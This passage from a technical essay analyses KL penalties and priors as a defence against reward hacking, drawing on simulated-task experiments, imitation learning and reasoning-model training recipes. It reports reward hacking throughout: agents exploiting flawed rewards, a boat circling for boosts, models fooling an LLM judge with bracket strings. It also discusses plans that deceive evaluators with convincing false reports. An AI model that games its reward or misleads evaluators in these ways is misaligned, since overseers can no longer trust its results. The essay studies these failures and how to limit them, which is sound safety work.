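$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],$$

which is the share of its time that the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The number γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. In a large simulator nobody can compute this measure exactly, so the researchers trained a network to tell the agent's states from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate how unusual each state was.

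They tested both kinds of penalty on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, an agent controlling a car on an on-ramp learned to stop there forever, so the cars on the highway never had to let anyone merge. In the glucose task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and in the pandemic task it left out the political downsides of some decisions. In the fourth task, a robot had to water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler made all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the true reward for each kind of penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

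| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

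The action penalty prevented the worst results in every task, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks it brought essentially no improvement on the reference policy. In the glucose task, a policy could keep its doses close to the reference while the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on states and actions closed 86 percent of the gap there between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. All these results use the penalty weight that performed best on the true reward, which a developer would not know.

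Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty on the average divergence between actions can never guarantee an improvement in true reward, whether it uses KL, χ² or another divergence of the same family. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance. If the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the reference policy is in the good state 37 percent of the time and the new policy 14 percent.

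Chatbots don't have this problem, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so a KL penalty on the tokens is also a penalty on the texts. The success of KL penalties in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they will work for agents, which can reach the same outcome through different actions and different outcomes by chance. Laidlaw and colleagues expected penalties on actions and penalties on outcomes to diverge once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use.

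So the best reply to this objection is to apply the prior to results. That works fairly well in simulators, but it has two limits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the lowest true reward compatible with a given correlation between proxy and true reward. Training against this worst case gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the derivation covers only states that the reference policy sometimes visits. In other states the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, because the correlation doesn't constrain it there.

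The other limit is that the best policy may have to go as far from the reference as a harmful one does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small simulated worlds. In each, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They asked whether any weight on a state-based penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With a KL penalty and one method of turning the agents' value estimates into policies, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one world and in none of the runs of the other three. With another method, it existed in 40, 50, 0 and 0 percent of runs in the four worlds.

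The objection is therefore strong against the usual KL penalty but weaker against the general idea of a prior. A prior over results can separate good policies from bad ones if the bad results are the unusual ones.

### Small departures add up

An image generator takes a fixed number of denoising steps and then starts again with fresh noise. An agent may act for a very long time, and its divergence from the reference policy grows with every action. If *P*_π is the distribution over complete histories of *T* steps that policy π produces, then

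$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the world's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so these cancel in the ratio and only the probabilities of the choices remain. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes the same equivalence when late steps count as much as early ones.

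At 0.001 nats per step, 10,000 steps add up to 10 nats, enough to turn a very rare behaviour into a constant one. The agent could copy the reference policy exactly for 9,999 steps and concentrate all 10 nats in a single decision, or it could lean slightly in one direction throughout. If the reference policy buys or sells one share at each step with equal probability, 0.001 nats per step allows the agent to buy 52.2 percent of the time. After 10,000 steps, it will hold about 450 more shares than it started with, a surplus that the reference policy would reach only about once in 250,000 runs.

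Training has some tendency to produce the concentrated version. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a method that rewards a language model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the whole chain of reasoning adds to the KL penalty at every token, while changing only the answer adds to it at a few. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving its reasoning as it was and always giving the popular answer.

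Errors in the prior also build up, even if nothing optimizes against it. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher meets can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, it could make up to 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 steps, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the number can grow with the square of *T* because the teacher never showed the imitator how to recover from mistakes the teacher didn't make. For continuous actions such as steering, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations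 don't help.

This is a problem for the first step of the hopeful argument, in which one number sets the balance between objective and prior. A setting that is mild for one reply can be extreme for a year of work. The obvious remedy is to set a KL budget for the whole history, as Cohen and colleagues did with their simulated teacher. This also limits how far the states visited can shift, because a state depends on the history that led to it. But the budget also counts harmless differences, such as a preference for one of two equally good routes, and it has to be tiny per decision if the agent runs for long. The objection has little force for short tasks that start afresh each time, but it rules out choosing β on such tasks and then leaving an agent to run for a long time.

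### A good result can be luck

Whether an image fits its label depends on the image itself, but a plan may make money only because the planner was lucky. This matters for methods, such as goal-directed guidance, that rely on what an agent typically did when things went well.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, which the recorded agent chose equally often. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the third is also a bad gamble. Of the recorded attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble that sometimes earns 1. An agent that imitates those attempts therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the gamble would still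 account for a third of the successes.

Paster and colleagues proved that an agent imitating histories that reached a goal will reliably reach it only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how the world responded to the agent's actions. The gambling example fails this condition, because knowing that the goal was reached implies that the gamble paid off.

Luck also breaks the equivalence between guidance and a KL penalty. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) describes planners that generate a whole sequence of future states and actions by removing noise, while a second network guides them toward high reward. This is the closest thing to image guidance that an agent can do, and the prior even covers the predicted results. But tilting whole futures toward high reward also tilts the luck in them. The two methods then choose action *a* with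 probabilities proportional to

$$\underbrace{\pi_0(a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid a\big]}_{\text{guided futures}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\pi_0(a)\;e^{\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]/\beta}}_{\text{KL penalty on actions}}.$$

Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −0.8. The prior gives each action a probability of one half, and β = 1. The guided planner takes the gamble 99.9 percent of the time, because guidance multiplies the weight of the rare win by *e*¹⁰. The agent trained with a KL penalty takes it about 14 percent of the time and earns 0.74 on average. It does better because training can change only the agent's choices, not the gamble's odds. Russo draws the same distinction between conditioning a whole history on success and using practical algorithms that hold the world's behaviour fixed. For pictures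 and chatbot replies the two formulas agree, since nothing random happens between the sample and its score.

One remedy, from Paster and colleagues, is to sort recorded histories into groups, using a network trained to make the groups useless for predicting the world's responses. They then label each history with its group's average return and train the agent to imitate histories with a high label. They tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The agent won 81 percent of games when conditioned on the group average, and 57 percent at best when conditioned on the actual return. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million moves, did not improve the results of conditioning on the actual return. Another remedy, *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), conditions on a learned summary of the future in order to separate what the agent controls from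 what it doesn't.

Russo's result that imitating correctly defined successes never lowers the success rate also still holds when luck affects outcomes. The imitator copies some lucky choices but cannot recreate the luck, so it improves less than it might have. If payoffs vary in size, one can scale them to lie between 0 and 1 and count each attempt as a success with probability equal to its scaled payoff. The guarantee then applies to the average payoff.

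So the comparison with images is flawed because a plan's success can depend on luck, but engineers know how to deal with most of this problem. The remaining risk is that planners that sample successful futures could look very well behaved in a predictable simulator and then gamble in the real world.

### Plans that only look good

Everyone can tell a face from a smear of face parts, but few people can tell whether a ten-year economic plan will do more good than harm. In the 2022 discussion of Grace's essay, several commenters saw this as the main flaw in the face analogy. A network that learns from human judgments of plans will learn what looks good to people, including plans they would reject if they understood them better. One commenter added that people do occasionally misjudge faces, and that the more important difference may be that people agree about faces but not about good futures.

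The commenter who had compared guidance to RLHF also imagined replacing the learned evaluator with many perfectly diligent human judges. He argued that an AI system trained to satisfy them could still build a Potemkin village, a false front that looks like success, unless fooling the judges was at least as hard as doing the task. That is often true of everyday tasks, but it becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

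A prior does little about this problem. Suppose an agent has to clean up a badly polluted lake on a small budget, and an evaluator reads its final report. Suppose also that, under an accurate model of human behaviour, one attempt in a million succeeds and one in a thousand ends in a convincing false report. The evaluator gives a true success a 99 percent probability of being good and a false report 90 percent. At *w* = 1, false reports outnumber successes by about 900 to 1. Each increase of 1 in *w* reduces that ratio by only about 9 percent, so the two become equally common at *w* ≈ 72. At that weight, every other mistake of the evaluator would also count 72 times over. If the evaluator can't distinguish false reports from successes at all, no value of *w* reduces the ratio.

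The prior in this example is correct, since people do write false reports more often than they work miracles. That makes the objection especially damaging to the third step of the hopeful argument, which requires the outputs that the objective overrates to be improbable, as fooling images are. But deception, flattery and neglect of whatever the boss doesn't check are common human behaviour.

The best reply is that evaluators will improve. A defender of diffusion planning pointed out that computers surpassed people at recognizing images long before they could generate realistic ones, so recognizing good plans may also prove easier than making them. Developers could keep retraining the evaluator as the planner improved, and could spend far more time examining plans than carrying them out. This is reasonable, but image classifiers learned from labels that people could supply correctly. Nobody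 has a large collection of plans correctly labeled by how good their results were, except for plans whose results are quick and easy to check. The reply therefore answers most of the objection for those plans, but little of it for the ambitious ones that make value fragility worth worrying about.

### Mistakes that can't be thrown away

Suppose one output in five is bad. Someone who generates four pictures and keeps the best will get nothing usable in about one batch out of 600. An agent that takes four actions without review will do at least one bad thing 59 percent of the time. Image generators therefore look safer than they are, because a person discards the bad pictures and they have no effect.

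This also limits the second step of the hopeful argument. People find the middle setting for pictures by going past it, but developers of an agent that can do permanent harm would have to stop before the setting where things go wrong, without having seen where that is.

An agent can write several plans and let people pick one, or try the plans in a simulator before acting, and many actions are easy to undo. For reversible actions, these precautions remove most of the difference between a plan and other samples. For irreversible actions, they help only as far as the reviewer or simulator can detect a bad plan, which is the previous difficulty again.

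### Unrealistic plans and realistic ones

The same defender of diffusion planning thought that critics had misread the danger, which he said was a realistic plan for the wrong thing. He agreed that too much guidance gives bizarre pictures, but the equivalent for a planner is a bizarre plan, which doesn't work, so people turn the guidance down. He compared the dangerous failure to asking for a picture of a happy child and getting a lifelike picture of a corpse. An image generator would do that because its evaluator couldn't tell the two apart, not because someone had maximized "facelikeness".

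Experience with diffusion planners supports part of this. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes the familiar tradeoff between following the goal and keeping the planned path realistic. It also finds that these planners tend to produce paths like those in their training data and have trouble combining parts of them into new solutions. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* presents a method for automatically detecting infeasible plans, some of which, such as a route that passes through a wall, are easy to reject.

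An unworkable plan can still do harm, because the agent may carry out its first step. Many planners generate a set of candidate plans, choose the one with the highest predicted value, carry out its first action and then plan again. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the chosen plan may begin with a step that is impossible from the current state, which makes the agent's behaviour brittle. In a maze, the agent may bump into a wall, but an agent controlling an insulin pump may give the patient the wrong dose. The claim that unworkable plans are harmless is more convincing for the largest harms, such as seizing control of a country, because these need a long series of steps that all work.

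Another commenter objected that diffusion planning is too weak to matter. In his view, developers who want exceptional results use tree search, which examines many possible sequences of actions one by one, and a strong search will exploit errors in its model of the world. Such a system is closer to activation maximization than to guidance. His objection is partly a forecast about which designs will prevail, and if he is right, we can learn little about the most capable agents from the comparison with image guidance.

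If the defender is right, though, the evaluator is the weak part of the system, and a stronger prior does not fix it. Suppose a plan needs 20 steps to work, and a crude planner gets each one right 70 percent of the time. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its plans succeed. If a better prior raises the figure to 99 percent per step, 82 percent succeed. Now suppose that one in a hundred of the plans the evaluator approves aims at the wrong thing. With the crude planner, a wrong plan succeeds about once in 125,000 attempts. With the better one, this happens about once in 122. The better prior makes good and bad plans more effective by the same factor, so the evaluator still determines the ratio between them.

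The method of Opryshko and colleagues has no penalty for leaving a reference policy, so it relies on the evaluator instead. Whenever the agent has a surprising experience, the program forecasts its future training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's *current* estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. An agent that finds a button worth a spurious 5 points would discard that experience, because its current estimate scores the button-pressing policy as worse at the task. If the evaluator's scores for both policies are within ε of their true value, a change that passes the test can lower the true value by at most 2ε, since each score can be off by ε.

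In seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. The researchers then removed the test and froze a reward model that had learned from harmless experience. This worked in five of the seven tasks, so a sound evaluator often worked without a prior or a test. In the other two, the reward model contained errors and the results were bad. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

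In the tomato task, stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers gave the evaluator a model that tracked the real tomatoes rather than their appearance. The method also needs initial experience that is free of exploits, and it cannot correct an evaluator that already rewards the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points by repeatedly collecting boosts instead of following the course. If the reward model has learned to reward boosts, the policy that circles forever gets the higher score and passes the test.

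## What can an optimizer held close to its prior not do?

An optimizer held close to its prior has trouble producing anything that the prior almost never produces, even when it would be much better than the usual outputs. So the prior may exclude the best plans while still allowing some bad ones. Developers of reasoning models have run into a version of this limit, and many have weakened the KL penalty, dropped it or changed the reference policy.

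### Typical faces and untypical futures

The commenter who compared guidance to RLHF in the 2022 discussion of Grace's essay thought the restraint works by trading quality for typicality. This works well for faces, because image collections contain many faces and an excellent picture of a face is still a typical image. But he expected most good futures to look very strange to people today, so a system that had to stay near the familiar could not bring them about. He also thought a prior on plans would rule out doing anything very different from what people have done before.

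The arithmetic in the earlier sections supports him on rare outputs. The cap that stops a quantilizer from making a disaster much more likely applies equally to a medical breakthrough. Under a KL penalty, a breakthrough with a prior probability of one in a trillion needs a reward about 27.6β higher than an ordinary output's to become as likely.

Still, a novel solution is not necessarily rare under the prior. A new proof can consist of steps that each look ordinary to a mathematician. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, but the KL divergence a policy needs depends on the total probability of all the outputs that would work. If one attempt in 10,000 from the prior succeeds, a policy needs a divergence of only 9.2 nats to succeed every time. The objection is stronger when nearly every part of the solution is unfamiliar.

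The commenter also made a testable prediction. Suppose someone trains a diffusion model on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then uses a classifier to guide it toward faces. He predicted that getting good faces would be very difficult or impossible, and that most attempts would look weird and nightmarish.

### Drawing what a model has never seen

Several of the experiments below come close to the one he described, though none matches it exactly. In *GUIDE* (2024), Cywiński, Deja and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images of only goldfish and tiger sharks. They guided it with a classifier trained on all the ImageNet classes, pushing equally strongly toward one of the two fish and toward a class the diffusion model had never seen. Every result was still a goldfish or a shark, but with features associated with the unseen class. Guidance toward "baguette" made the fish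 oblong, and guidance toward other classes put hay or snow in the background.

These pictures are odd but not nightmarish. However, half of the guidance was toward a fish, so the experiment doesn't show what guidance toward baguettes alone would have done. A prior over two kinds of fish is also far poorer than a prior over everything except faces.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, report a test with a richer prior, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, with four bird species as the targets. They say three of the species are absent from ImageNet and the fourth, the Lucifer hummingbird, overlaps only loosely with its general hummingbird class. In their results for seven methods that follow a classifier's gradient, a separate classifier recognized the intended species in 0 to 2.2 percent of the pictures. On four classes that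 ImageNet does contain, the best of the seven methods reached 59.8 percent. Its FID was also worse for the birds, at 259 compared with 165.

Some of this gap reflects how hard it is to tell species apart, since a decent picture of the wrong bird counts as a failure. But rarity seems to matter even within the training data. On a collection of celebrity faces in which 1 percent are blond men, one of the gradient methods succeeded 93 percent of the time when the target was a young woman and 47 percent when it was a blond man.

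Wang and colleagues did better on the birds by using example photographs of each species. They calculated how the examples differ from other images, both in pixels and in the diffusion model's internal activations, and steered generation along those differences. Accuracy rose to 14.1 percent and FID improved to 72, but only 2.7 percent of the fairy tern images were recognizable as fairy terns.

Examples help even more when they change the prior itself. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on 9 million photographs after filtering out almost all paintings and drawings. With a method that transfers an artist's style without retraining the generator, its pictures scored 0.22 for similarity to the artist's work. The same method scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a huge number of artworks. Lightly fine-tuning the photograph model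 on 9 to 50 paintings per artist raised its score to 0.34. For style, people preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures 76 percent of the time to those Stable Diffusion made when given only the artist's name. So the photograph model could learn to paint from about two dozen examples, but only when it was trained on them.

One result suggests the opposite. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recovered human faces with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms. They hid 70 percent of the pixels in a photograph of a face and added noise to the rest, then searched for starting noise that the bedroom model would turn into a picture matching the visible pixels. Early in the search the picture looked like a room with straight edges, and it gradually turned into the right face. The results scored 32.76 decibels on a standard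 measure of accuracy, compared with 31.98 for an established method with a full-strength face model.

This worked because the visible pixels supplied about 60,000 numbers, enough to exclude almost every wrong picture. In Jia and colleagues' mathematical model of this result, the chance of settling on the wrong picture shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements. A label chosen from 1,000 equally common classes narrows the possibilities by a factor of only 1,000, or 6.9 nats. When the researchers hid one large square of a picture of a church instead of scattered pixels, the visible part gave little information about what was missing, and a model trained on faces filled the hole with something like a face.

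The prediction is therefore fairly accurate for guidance by a label, although the failures often look like familiar things with strange features. It isn't universal, since the Plug and Play generator learned mostly from pictures of objects but could still produce ballrooms. An optimizer can also produce something quite foreign to its prior if the objective describes the thing in enough detail. For a good future, that would mean a description about as complete as a photograph with 30 percent of its pixels showing, and people turned to learned values because such a description is hard to write.

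### Moving the prior

The defender of diffusion planning replied that developers can retrain the planning model on its own attempts, and that it will eventually learn to do new things. He added that people don't seem to find it hard to plan for strange future situations.

In language model training, the nearest equivalent is a reference reset, which He and colleagues also used on image models. The current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues. Suppose each round reaches its optimum with the same reward and the same β. Each round then multiplies the previous policy by the same exponential factor:

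$$\pi_k(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

As Ackermann and colleagues also derive, *k* rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a penalty weight of β/*k*. For the four medical replies, repeated rounds at the mild setting of β = 4 give these results:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original (nats) | Average true value |
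|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 0.98 | −1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.46 | −5.37 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.4 nats from its latest reference. The four steps add up to about 0.6 nats, but the final policy is 3.46 nats from the original, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. A developer who watched only the penalty would see a series of small, reasonable steps. Resetting the reference also multiplies a quantilizer's cap from round to round, as repeated decisions do, so limiting each step doesn't bound the total change.

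Resets also make the prior less independent of the objective. The original prior was useful because it had learned from examples that had nothing to do with the objective. After a reset, the prior includes whatever the objective overrated in the last round, so those outputs count as normal in the next. The defender's reply is more convincing for the part of a system that predicts what will happen, since real results can correct its mistakes. A model of which actions are normal gets no such correction when it learns from the system's own choices.

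Resets have sometimes helped a lot in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. That judge rated a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries above human-written ones 62.2 percent of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1 percent with resets. Resets also clearly helped two of the other three models and made no real difference to the third. No fixed β did as well, although in theory a smaller β has the same optimum as resetting. Ackermann and colleagues think that continuing each round after the reward levels off moves the policy toward the flatter regions that their steepness penalty also favors, which gives the next round a better starting point. On a broader set of instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and worse for the largest. These runs reset the reference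 a limited number of times, so they don't show that it's safe to keep resetting.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed reference can also make learning extremely slow, which is another reason for resets. In one constructed case, the original model gives the best reply at least one time in six, but training on reward makes that reply exponentially rare for a while, as other fairly good replies gain probability. The average reward rises during this period, then stalls because the policy almost never samples the best reply. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy in the end is too weak to keep the best reply common along the way.

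A strong penalty with regular resets avoids the problem, and Huang and colleagues prove that for a simplified kind of policy it reaches the highest possible reward. The number of samples and training steps still depends on how often the original model finds the best reply, so something the model almost never does still takes many samples and steps to learn. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct, whereas the penalty was meant to keep the model from maximizing a flawed reward.

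### Staying near a poor reference

The limit matters most when the reference policy is bad at the task. Under the bell-curve assumption of Aouad and colleagues, a budget of 10 nats allows a gain of at most about 4.5 standard deviations, and the result may still be poor if the reference policy performs badly enough.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this on versions of the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. The reference policies were weak. The tomato policy watered only some of the plants, and the traffic and glucose policies imitated a few demonstrations. The researchers trained agents on the flawed rewards, using whichever of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties worked best.

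Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested these agents against a method that compares behaviour with the reference policy's but doesn't penalize departures from it. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the reference's. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that lost the comparison, then repeats the process. This method did better than the penalties and beat the reference policy in all four tasks. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. The researchers conclude that their references weren't good enough for any of the penalties to work well.

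The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the answers came from the true reward and not from people. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so training still had to stop at some point. Even so, a penalty toward human behaviour holds an agent back most in tasks that people do badly, which are often the tasks they most want help with.

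### Do developers accept the limit?

When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, developers have good reason to accept this limit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that people gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL weight of 0 or 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Reasoning models are different because much of their training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops the KL penalty. Its developers consider the penalty unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. They set the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one because learned reward models invite reward hacking. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models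 that use software tools while they reason, also sets the penalty's weight to zero. Ackermann and colleagues name the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those who dropped the penalty, and the Kimi team among those who kept it to make training more stable.

Some training recipes keep a very small penalty. *Through the Valley* (2025), which trains small models to reason at length, uses a weight of 0.0001. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses the same weight and reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty. Its developers suspect that the collapse has to do with their particular task, reasoning about space from video.

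Other developers reset the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.001. Its developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies unusually long training runs, reports that a KL penalty keeps answers varied and protects against misleading rewards. But as training goes on, the penalty can outweigh the rest of the objective and the model nearly stops learning, so the developers periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy.

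These weights aren't strictly comparable, because recipes differ in how they scale rewards and average the penalty over tokens. Many recipes without a KL penalty still clip each update, which limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. Even so, few of the recipes are designed to keep a reasoning model near its original reference.

When answers can be checked, a small KL penalty should in theory take very little off the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the original model is right 10 percent of the time. A policy that is always right, but keeps the original model's relative probabilities among correct answers, is ln 10 or 2.3 nats away from that model. At β = 0.001 the penalty takes 0.0023 off a reward of 1. Even for a problem the model solves once in a million attempts, it takes off only 0.014. Without any penalty, all policies that are always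 right score the same, including one that gives the same solution every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty determines which of them is optimal. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the original model conditioned on being right, which keeps the variety of its correct solutions.

Ackermann and colleagues measured how much staying close to the prior reduces performance in practice. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with either a fixed rule or another language model judging the answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved.

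| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, fixed rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion, fixed rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion, model as judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion, model as judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

When a fixed rule scored the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger model's by almost nothing. With a language model as judge, training without the penalty ruined the larger model. It produced strings of brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded even though it had been given the correct answers.

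So mild optimization sacrifices fairly little where the proxy is reliable, and this evidence suggests that developers mainly abandon it in those cases. They tend to keep it where the reward is easier to exploit. For example, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) penalizes divergence from the initial model with a weight of 0.01 and also stops training at step 200 of a planned 300. This small sample of published recipes may not represent what companies do with their most capable models.

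A checkable answer is also a reliable proxy only for what the check covers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and a required format, with no written examples to imitate. Its reasoning kept improving, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek addressed this in the next model, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with training on written examples. In the visual-spatial experiments, models sometimes left the reasoning section blank and gave only an answer. When the developers added a reward for length, the models padded some replies with extra empty tags. Neither behavior makes an answer wrong, so a rule that checks only the answer cannot discourage it.
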